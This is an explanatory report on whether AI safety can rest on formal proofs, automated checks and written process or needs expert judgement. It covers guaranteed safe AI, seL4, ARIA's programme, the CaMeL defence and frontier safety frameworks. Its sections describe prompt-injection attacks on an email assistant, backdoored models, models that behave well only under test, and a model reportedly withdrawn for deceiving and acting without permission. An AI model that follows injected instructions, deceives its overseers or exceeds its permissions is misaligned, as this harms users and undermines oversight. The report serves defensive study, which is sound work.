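# Can AI Safety Be Reduced to Formal Checks and Process, or Does It Need Expert Judgement?

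## What it means to formalise safety work

People who work in AI safety and AI security try to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through attacks or misuse. They disagree about how much of this work they can turn into proofs, automated tests and written procedures, and how much depends on experienced people deciding what could go wrong and what to do about it. To formalise a requirement means to state it so that someone can check or follow it without fresh judgement. A speed limit is formal in this sense, whereas "drive with due care" requires judgement from the driver, and perhaps later from a court.

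The answer decides, to begin with, what a company can automate. If a rule settles whether an AI system may take some action, software can apply the rule a million times a day. If the decision takes a person, that person becomes the bottleneck. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security firm Irregular and elsewhere, expect people who must approve a stream of AI actions to tire and start rubber-stamping them. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as they disclose.)

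Formalisation also determines what an outside auditor can check. An auditor can rerun a test or read a sign-off sheet, but it is harder to tell whether the company worried about the right dangers. Gekker and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what to test, and warn that without tests of real-world outcomes, compliance could turn into box-checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for automated and reproducible audit procedures wherever feasible, and also for auditors who are free to pick their own methods and change the scope as problems turn up. They add that much of what an auditor needs to see is confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

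Formalisation also affects whom a firm needs to hire. Competent engineers can run a test suite and follow a checklist, but if safety depends on noticing threats that are on no list, the firm needs experienced people who know both AI systems and how attackers think, and they are in short supply.

### The steps of the work

A claim about formalising safety work can be true of one part of the job and false of another, so each part should be considered separately. Security engineers split the job into steps. They describe the system's parts, its users, and the places where data enters and leaves. They find the threats, meaning who or what could cause harm through the system, and how. They rank those threats, because nobody has the time or money to deal with all of them, and choose mitigations, which are measures that make a threat less likely or less harmful. Engineers then build the measures,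 someone checks that they work, and someone with the authority decides whether to release the system.

The first three steps make up threat modelling. *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from OWASP, a community of software security practitioners, also includes the choice of remedy, and most published lists divide the steps slightly differently. *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out seven steps: prepare, categorise the system by the impact of a failure, select controls (NIST's word for mitigations) from a catalogue, implement them, assess them, have a senior official authorise the system, and monitor it afterwards. Finding threats is part of the risk assessments that guide the selection of controls, rather than a separate step, so a reader who saw only the seven headings could miss it.

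Safety engineers for aircraft and nuclear plants spend far more effort on that early part. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, list eight steps, five of which come before anyone specifies how the system will work. In those five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system is for, look for hazards (circumstances that could lead to harm), write safety requirements, and confirm that the requirements deal with every hazard. They repeat the process until no new hazards appear. For example, if they add a fire suppression system to deal with fires in an aircraft's electronics bay, they must then ask what happens when the suppression system itself fails.

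Risk management for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or within about a year of the state of the art, has similar stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

### Proof, automated check and written process

One requirement can show how the degrees of formalising differ. Gekker and colleagues propose limiting how much data an AI agent (an AI model that acts through other software) can upload to outside networks. Suppose a company sets such a limit for one of its machines.

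It could try to prove that the limit holds. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes formal verification as deriving guarantees by deduction from fully specified rules and symbols. An engineer writes a model of the system, *M*, which fixes every sequence of events that can occur in it. The engineer also writes a specification, *φ*, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. Here, *φ* requires that the running total of outgoing data never exceed the limit. The proof then shows that *φ* is true of every run that *M* allows, including runs nobody would have thought to try. *Agents as Software* (2026) sets out a programme of this kind for AI agents, with specifications that range over formal models of an agent's execution.

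The resulting guarantee applies only to the model *M*. If the real machine has a second network connection that the engineer left out of the model, data can leave through it even though the proof is correct. Gekker and colleagues say that formal verification makes properties hold under all possible conditions, but this is true only for the conditions that the model represents.

The company could instead use an automated check, which is a test, evaluation, classifier or monitor that software runs and that returns a result without a person deciding. For example, it might write a script that tries to push data past the limit in 300 different ways, and find that every attempt in this sample fails. A system that lets through one attempt in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 trials. So passing is fair evidence that the rate of successful attempts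 is below 1 per cent, but very weak evidence that it is below one in a million. Even the first inference holds only if the 300 attempts resemble what the system will encounter later. A monitor on live traffic partly avoids this problem because it checks every case, but someone still has to estimate from a sample how often it gets a case wrong.

The easiest way to formalise the limit is to write it into process: the steps, thresholds, documents and sign-offs that people in an organisation must follow. For example, before each release an engineer reviews the network settings, fills in a form and gets a manager's signature. This creates a record that people followed the steps, which is especially useful when something goes wrong and investigators want to know who approved what. But the record does not show whether the settings actually keep the data in, so Gekker and colleagues want auditors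 to test the implementation as well as the documentation.

The main documents of this kind at frontier companies are frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Many of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Another document of this kind is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), quoting the standard definition, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

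A company can combine these methods. Engineers might prove that a small guard program blocks uploads past the limit, test the guard on the real machine in case the proof's model of the machine was wrong, and adopt a policy that forbids release until both results are recorded.

Expert judgement is a decision by an experienced person that no available rule or test settles. The data limit needed several such decisions before anyone could prove, test or sign anything. Somebody chose the figure, and somebody decided to worry about the network rather than a stolen disk. Somebody will also have to decide whether 300 attempts were enough, and what to do if one gets through the day before a launch. Process often includes a step for such a decision without determining the outcome. For example, NIST's list names the official who must authorise the system but leaves the verdict to that official.

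The word "available" matters in that definition because the border between rule and judgement can move. A decision that takes an expert this year may become routine once somebody works out how the expert makes it and writes that down. Having a person involved also doesn't show that a decision uses judgement. A clerk who confirms that a form carries a signature is following a rule, and so, in effect, is a tired reviewer who approves everything.

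### Safety, security and the adversary who adapts

In classical engineering, safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm the surroundings do to the system. For AI, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with unintended failures under safety and deliberate attacks under security. Security then includes harm that an adversary does through a system as well as harm to it. For example, someone could remotely hijack a self-driving car that is safe in ordinary use and hurt people with it. Many AI researchers use "safety" more broadly for the whole range of harms, including malicious use, and in that sense the argument over formalising is about AI safety in general.

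The distinction matters to that argument because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to the checks meant to stop them. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To catch random corruption on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula, and Bob recomputes it and compares. Noise will almost never alter the message and the checksum so that they still match. But an adversary called Eve can easily change the message, run the public formula again and attach the new number. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

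Formal checks can work against attackers as well as accidents. The keyed code is as mechanical as the checksum, but it holds up against attackers because its designers planned for them, and only while the key stays secret. A formal check fails against an attacker when its author did not foresee one, or when the attacker can study the check and get around it.

The second situation is common with language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can hide instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or a CV, and the system may follow them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers to be wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword the same instruction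 in endless ways.

An adversary also changes what a measurement means. Suppose a filter misses one in a thousand hostile messages on a test set. If an attacker sends ten thousand variations and the filter misses them at the same rate, about ten will get through. The attacker needs only one, and can then use it again. The average on the test set is accurate, but it doesn't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

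Some threats fall under both safety and security. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a safety problem because nobody meant any harm. But Gekker and colleagues consider AI agents that exploit weaknesses in the machines they run on. For the person writing the check, such an agent is much more like an attacker than random noise.

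### An example: the email assistant

An ordinary product can show what each approach would have to deal with. Take a company that builds an assistant to answer its incoming email. The assistant has five parts: a mailbox, a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece), a database of customer records, a mail server that sends messages out, and a controller (conventional software that connects the other four). The company has also given the model standing instructions on matters such as tone and which requests to handle. Data moves as follows.

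1. Anyone in the world can write to the company's address, and the message lands in the mailbox.
2. The controller copies the message into a prompt, the text from which the model works, after the company's standing instructions.
3. The model returns a request for a customer's record, and the controller runs the query on the database.
4. The controller adds the record to the same prompt.
5. The model writes a reply and names a recipient, and the controller passes both to the mail server, which sends the reply out of the company.

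OWASP advises marking trust boundaries when describing a system. These are the places where data passes between parties who do not trust each other equally. Email crosses one when it enters the company and another when it leaves. Inside, the company's instructions, a stranger's message and a customer's record all end up in a single piece of text. This design is common. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes an email and calendar assistant and a customer-service chatbot among its ten case studies, and the assistant described here has features of both.

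### Three views and four disputes

Some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe. Their most ambitious proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, would check a system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. Others rely on written processes, in which a company commits to thresholds and sign-offs before it knows what its next model can do, and auditors confirm that it kept to them. Still others think the outcome depends mainly on experienced people doing the threat modelling and choosing the mitigations. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome automated checks where they exist, but say that finding hazards and writing good safety requirements still takes human skill. Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Gekker and colleagues, for example, recommend formal verification, permission rules, a risk management framework and threat modelling as complements. The disagreement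 is about which approach to rely on most.

The debate involves four questions. The first is whether anybody can state safety requirements precisely enough to check them. A cap on outgoing data is fairly easy to express formally, but it is much less clear that "do not mislead the customer" can be. The second is whether rules that a company sets in advance can keep up with new models, or whether thresholds and test suites become outdated between releases. The third is how far to rely on experts, since people dispute how often they are right, how much they agree with one another, and whether companies act on their advice when it is expensive. The newest question is whether AI systems can supply the expertise. If a model can find the threats to the email assistant and choose the mitigations as well as an experienced engineer can, expertise is no longer scarce, though someone will still need a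 way to tell whether the model's list of threats is any good.

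## The case for mathematical proof

People who want AI safety to rest on proof start from the limits of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also describe cases in which more testing would hardly help. Someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and use cryptography to make the trigger extremely hard to find. A system might also pick up on features peculiar to the test environment and behave well only there.

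A system can also make its own clean test record out of date by changing how people around it behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test miles would then be a poor guide to how the car will perform.

They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, though better materials and inspection presumably helped too. They want AI to make the same move from trial and error to calculating in advance what will work.

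### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI refers to a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety. They use a mathematical world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a mathematical safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This is ordinary formal verification with a much larger *M*. In the upload example *M* covered one machine, but here it has to cover whatever part of the world the system could harm.

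Without a world model, engineers can verify only a system's outputs, and most harm comes from the effects those outputs have later. One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that somebody could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The letters of a sequence aren't enough to determine this, so the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. The AI screening the orders then has to show, for each sequence, that the risk stays below a set bound.

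Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5. A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and level 4 requires proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Human beings are much harder to model, so instead of predicting what a person will do, the proposed model includes a set of things the person might do, and the verifier must establish safety for every one. For a pedestrian, the proof has to cover stopping, walking on and turning back. However, a car that must be safe against everything a pedestrian could conceivably do may be so cautious that it hardly moves.

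Proponents of proof answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is one in ten thousand, this guarantees about 90 per cent over a thousand steps, but only about 37 per cent over ten thousand. So a valid proof can still leave a weak guarantee when a system runs for a long time, and somebody has to know *ε*. Proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs explicitly.

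The specification has levels too, from 0 to 7. At level 1 a pool of human judges relies on intuition, at level 3 people write formal rules for a few tractable properties, and a level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a word such as "harmful" is very hard to define formally, and other researchers doubt that anyone can specify such requirements. But a system can have a precise requirement even when its parts do not. For example, nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car must not hit anyone" is a statement about positions and speeds.

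The verifier doesn't have to prove that failure is impossible. On a scale of verification strength from 0 to 10, ad hoc testing is at level 1 and automated attacks on the system from outside are at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the space of possible cases remains unexplored. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which need not be zero, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

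Much of the proposal's appeal is that the verifier can check each output of an AI system before anyone acts on it, so nobody needs to understand the neural network that produced the output. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect costs to fall over time, because a good specification and a good verifier can be reused for the next model, while thorough testing has to start again with each one. And since anyone can check a certificate, it could help parties that don't trust each other, as verification has done for nuclear treaties. They regard this approach as one part of a portfolio that still includes testing.

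### Why nothing weaker than proof would do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. Such a system might overcome human supervisors by persuading, bribing or blackmailing them. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so a guarantee based on proof would not weaken as AI improves.

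"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" justifies the "only" in its title with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. The paper argues that because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated in some way. It adds that a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

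The theorem ensures that a proof exists, but not that it is short enough to find. For a finite machine, the proof might consist of checking every state, and even a small computer has far more states than anyone could list. So a company that fails to find a proof can't conclude that its system has a flaw. That leaves Tegmark and Omohundro with a claim about knowledge. They distinguish a world that happens to turn out safe from one in which people have very good reason to be confident of its safety, and they trust only proof to provide that confidence against an adversary who can manufacture other kinds of evidence.

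Their plan divides the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a program needs, writing its specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do nearly all of this, but people would stay responsible for the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. The result would be proof-carrying code, which is software that can produce, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would run only this kind of software. For example, if a terrorist group had a design for a virus, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, and neither would the drones meant to spread the virus.

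Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in such a world would generally not be neural networks, because language models are too messy inside to verify. Networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would extract what they had learnt and rewrite it as ordinary code. This is probably the most speculative step in the plan, though it isn't needed in the version where a verifier approves each output.

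### How a proof checker works

All these proposals let an untrusted AI write the proofs. That sounds reckless until one looks at what a proof checker does. A formal proof is a list of lines. Each line must be an axiom or a stated assumption, or it must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One such rule allows *B* to follow from the two lines *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Take the upload limit again, and let *G* stand for "every upload passes through the guard program", *B* for "the guard blocks any upload that would exceed the limit", and *L* for "the total never exceeds the limit". The proof is:

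1. *G* (assumption about the machine)
2. *B* (proved earlier from the guard's code)
3. *G* → (*B* → *L*) (proved earlier)
4. *B* → *L* (from lines 1 and 3)
5. *L* (from lines 2 and 4)

The checker goes through the list, compares symbols, and stops at the first line that doesn't fit. It needs no information about guards or uploads. If a dishonest prover wrote *L* right after line 2, no rule would yield that line and the checker would reject the proof. Real proofs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but each step is as routine as these.

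Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting the problem makes the search much smaller. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-digit strings of zeros and ones, but only about 2.1 million to search if the two 20-digit halves can be found separately. AI has improved quickly at this kind of search. Checking a proof is mechanical. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

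Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. People have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, the axioms, and the statement being proved, but not the AI that wrote the proof. If a deceptive AI submits an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. The AI could still submit a valid proof of a statement that differs from what people meant, or one that relies on a false assumption. Line 1, for example, would be false if the machine had a second network connection.

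### seL4 and the helicopter that the attackers could not take over

The best evidence that mathematical proof works on real machines comes from ordinary software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and that its correctness proof has about 480,000. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct, and nine more on the tools for the proof.

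The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code does what the specification requires in every case, a property called functional correctness. This rules out many kinds of bugs that attackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, that it can keep programs in separate partitions from leaking information to each other, and that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The information-flow proof alone took 27,756 lines and roughly 51 person-months, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015). On the standard speed test, seL4 needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

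According to *HYDRA* (2017), the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works to its specification and that nobody has tampered with it, that the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory are switched off or trusted. It also doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program gives away a secret by how long it takes to do something. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) confirms that the later information-flow proofs didn't cover them either. People have found errors in similar unproven parts of other verified software. Still, an attacker or auditor of seL4 has a list of places to look, which most software doesn't provide.

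HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, applied formal methods to vehicles and hired professional attackers to test the results. The attackers had all the source code and design documents but were not allowed physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. They attacked the original vehicles first, and within six weeks had found serious weaknesses in every one. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, crash its operator's computer and fly it themselves.

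The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message the aircraft received would eventually reach the motor controller. The attackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

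In the next phase the team ran seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer, with the security-critical code in one partition and Linux running an unverified camera application in the other. Boeing did the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. This time the attackers started with administrator rights over the Linux partition. After six weeks they had not escaped the partition or disturbed either vehicle's flight. When they attacked the quadcopter in the air, they wrecked the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying.

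The quadcopter's first improvement is weak evidence for proof. The original had practically no security, and the team also changed its hardware and architecture and added authentication, so competent engineering without proofs might have stopped the same attackers. The partition test is stronger evidence, because the seL4 theorem is specifically about resisting someone who already controls half the computer. But the test involved only one set of attackers, who had six weeks at a time. Fisher also led the programme, and her co-authors worked at DARPA.

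Nobody verified everything on these vehicles, and Fisher and colleagues advise against trying. They recommend verifying only the few components on which the rest depends, partly because proofs take so much work. The seL4 kernel needed 48 lines of proof for each line of code. certiKOS, another verified kernel they list, needed about nine, but even the projects that took less work required rare skills. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide below 5,000. AI that writes proofs would do more than anything else to expand what is practical to verify, which is why advocates of guaranteed safe AI rely on it so heavily.

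### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would combine scientific world models with proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

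The work had three technical areas. The first would build languages and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, the second would develop the machine learning, and the third would test the gatekeeper on real problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) planned to award the machine-learning work to a single organisation. The agency set aside £18 million for it and funded a first phase that gave up to five teams three and a half months to write full proposals.

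ARIA never made the award. In its November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the team would have been funded to develop now seemed likely to emerge without its work. He thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, and he and ARIA's managers stopped the process shortly before applications closed.

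The agency moved the money into the tools, which had been meant for controlling physical systems. They would now also cover the verification of software and hardware, and systems of several AI agents whose work people can audit. Dalrymple suggested demonstrating the tools with a formally verified firewall to secure connections over the open internet, which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now often use instead of dedicated wires. He cited HACMS as the precedent and expected AI to make the same kind of proof faster and cheaper. He also thought the tools could help train AI. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, but a proof checker accepts only code that is correct in all cases.

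Faster progress then led ARIA to drop the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turn to cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first plan had rested on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false. The gatekeeper was meant to show a safer way of deploying such AI than an open chat interface. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She writes that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

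ARIA's immediate aim is now to use AI to verify critical software. In June 2026 *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from within the agency, announced £20 million for this. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page says a central partner will attack each verified system. Further teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

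This is partly a retreat. The programme no longer plans the demonstration that was supposed to persuade the world to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers, and its new plan resembles HACMS with AI doing the proofs. But the agency stopped the machine-learning work because it expected the provers to come sooner than planned, and the whole case for proof depends on their arrival. Ammann acknowledges in her thesis that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme funds research into helping people write and audit them.

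### CaMeL: proof against prompt injection

A verified kernel would do little to protect the email assistant. The assistant is already allowed to read the customer database and send mail, so a prompt injection attacker only has to get it to misuse those permissions and doesn't need to break out of a partition. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design that applies the same discipline to the flow of text and data through an AI agent.

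The system uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which the interpreter runs. When a step requires making sense of untrusted text, such as a web page or an incoming email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces this division to the programmer Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern.

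The separation protects the sequence of steps, but an attacker can still corrupt the values that go into them. CaMeL therefore labels each value with a "capability" that records where the value came from and who may receive it. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it runs a security policy, a small Python function that inspects the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

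The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot change which steps the agent takes, and that data cannot go anywhere the policies forbid. Both parts hold even if an attacker completely fools the quarantined model, provided that the interpreter and the labels work correctly. Using Python makes that condition harder to meet. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

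Security makes agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with planted attacks, against 84 per cent for undefended agents, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. In the rerun reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with policy checks on blocked every attack, but its task completion collapsed. The loss evidently depends a good deal on the model and the test set-up. CaMeL also ran significantly slower than lightweight defences in the *ToolFence* (2026) tests.

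One drawback is that the privileged model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so somebody must document the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, reports that this documentation was necessary for reasonable performance and describes it as a modest, one-off job.

The rerun also showed how much the design's security depends on its policies. With policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running on the MiMo-v2.5 model. Two further attacks succeeded where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, which gave the attacker the control that the design is meant to prevent.

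Later designs try to improve on CaMeL, whose policies cover one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", so that engineers can check a plan before it runs and require that something eventually happens. In the comparison by *The LLMbda Calculus*, another newer system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of task completion. If that result holds up elsewhere, CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its particular design rather than from the general approach. A few attacks still succeed without breaking any rule about where data may go, and the same cases appeared in four independent systems.

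### A policy for the email assistant

CaMeL starts from a trusted user's request, but the people who write to the email assistant are strangers. The company's standing instructions would have to replace that request. The privileged model could use them to write the following program before any message arrives.

1. Take the new message.
2. Have the quarantined model find the customer number in it.
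3. Fetch the record with that number.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the message and the record.
5. Send the reply to the sender.

A message that orders the assistant to email the whole database to a rival now has no effect, because no step in the program does that. But if a stranger writes in and gives another customer's number, say Ann's, the program fetches Ann's record and sends it to the stranger. The attack works without a hidden instruction and with every step running as planned, since the attacker only has to control one value, the customer number.

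The company therefore needs a policy on sending mail. In plain words, a message may contain information from a customer's record only if it goes to the address that the company holds for that customer. As a rule:

```
allow send(recipient, body) only if
    for every customer record r in sources(body):
        recipient = address_on_file(r)
otherwise deny: "contains another customer's record"
```

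Here `sources(body)` lists where the reply's text came from. The interpreter builds this list from the labels, so the quarantined model cannot shorten it, even if it outputs that the reply contains nothing private. For the stranger's message, the list includes Ann's record and the recipient's address is not hers, so the interpreter blocks the reply. This protection holds for every possible message, which no filter for suspicious phrases can guarantee. For a complete proof, the company would also have to verify the interpreter.

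The rule also stops some honest people. Unless the company passes refused replies to its staff, Ann gets no answer if she writes from a new address, and neither does her accountant. The rule also lets some fraud through, because it controls where data goes but doesn't check whether the text is true. If someone forges a message from Ann asking the assistant to confirm "our new bank details", the reply goes to Ann's real address, as the rule requires, but may contain the forger's account number.

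CaMeL can enforce policies, but somebody at the company has to write one for each tool that could do damage. The industry and government leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to consider this kind of work more pressing than formal verification of security properties, which they ranked ninth in importance among the priorities for AI security. They ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third. An engineer can write the rule above in a few minutes, but someone must first decide whether accountants get an answer, and someone will have to review the rule when the company adds a tool or starts keeping two addresses for each customer.

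## The case for written rules and process

The email assistant's rule protects customers only as long as somebody keeps it up to date. The engineer who wrote it may leave, or a sales director may ask to postpone a review so that a new tool can go live by Friday. People who favour written process want a company to decide in advance, and in writing, what it will do in such situations.

Supporters of written rules mainly cite commercial pressure. Before a model exists, nobody has promised it to customers, so a company can easily agree that a dangerous one will have to wait for better safeguards. A month before launch, the same decision costs a lot of money, and the people making it have spent a year on the model. If the company has published its threshold for waiting, outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised. Rules that also cover competitors make restraint cheaper, because no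 company loses customers by being the only one to wait. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so these standards would bind his own company, though they would also bind its rivals.

Written process also lets other people check the reasons behind a safety judgement. If an experienced engineer says only that a model seems safe, an auditor can't check her reasoning. Once she writes down what she tested and what she assumed, the auditor can look for weak assumptions.

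Finally, a written procedure doesn't depend on particular people being present. Engineers who follow one will check the network settings even when the colleague who always remembers to is on holiday. A procedure can also assign an unpleasant job, such as writing down the reasons to stop a project, to someone who would not have volunteered.

There is some evidence that tests can stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as ordinary business, since users would not have liked the model. The case therefore does not show whether a company would follow its rules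 when they forbid releasing a model that customers badly want.

### A safety framework, step by step

METR, a research group that tests frontier models, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August.

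In most of these frameworks, the company names a threat, sets a threshold, evaluates the model, adds the safeguards that the result calls for, and then has someone sign off. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, shows how these steps work and where people still decide. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

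The first step is to identify the threats. OpenAI covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It currently sorts these risks into four categories: cyber attacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. It chose the categories through what it calls a holistic assessment, using its own research and, where appropriate, advice from outside experts and governments. No rule determines when to add a category, so this step depends on judgement.

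OpenAI arranges its thresholds in three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for weapons when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is useful because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any model crossing the line. But somebody still has to decide how much assistance is meaningful. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. Companies also differ on how far to formalise their thresholds. Microsoft says in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

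The evaluation is the most formal step. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that it can repeat at scale, with score levels set in advance. These tests measure proxies, so a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. People then consider how sound the tests were and look at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. They make "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also treats any single measurement as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better prompting or tools might later reveal more. When it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has assumed that the model had, but it doesn't promise to do so every time.

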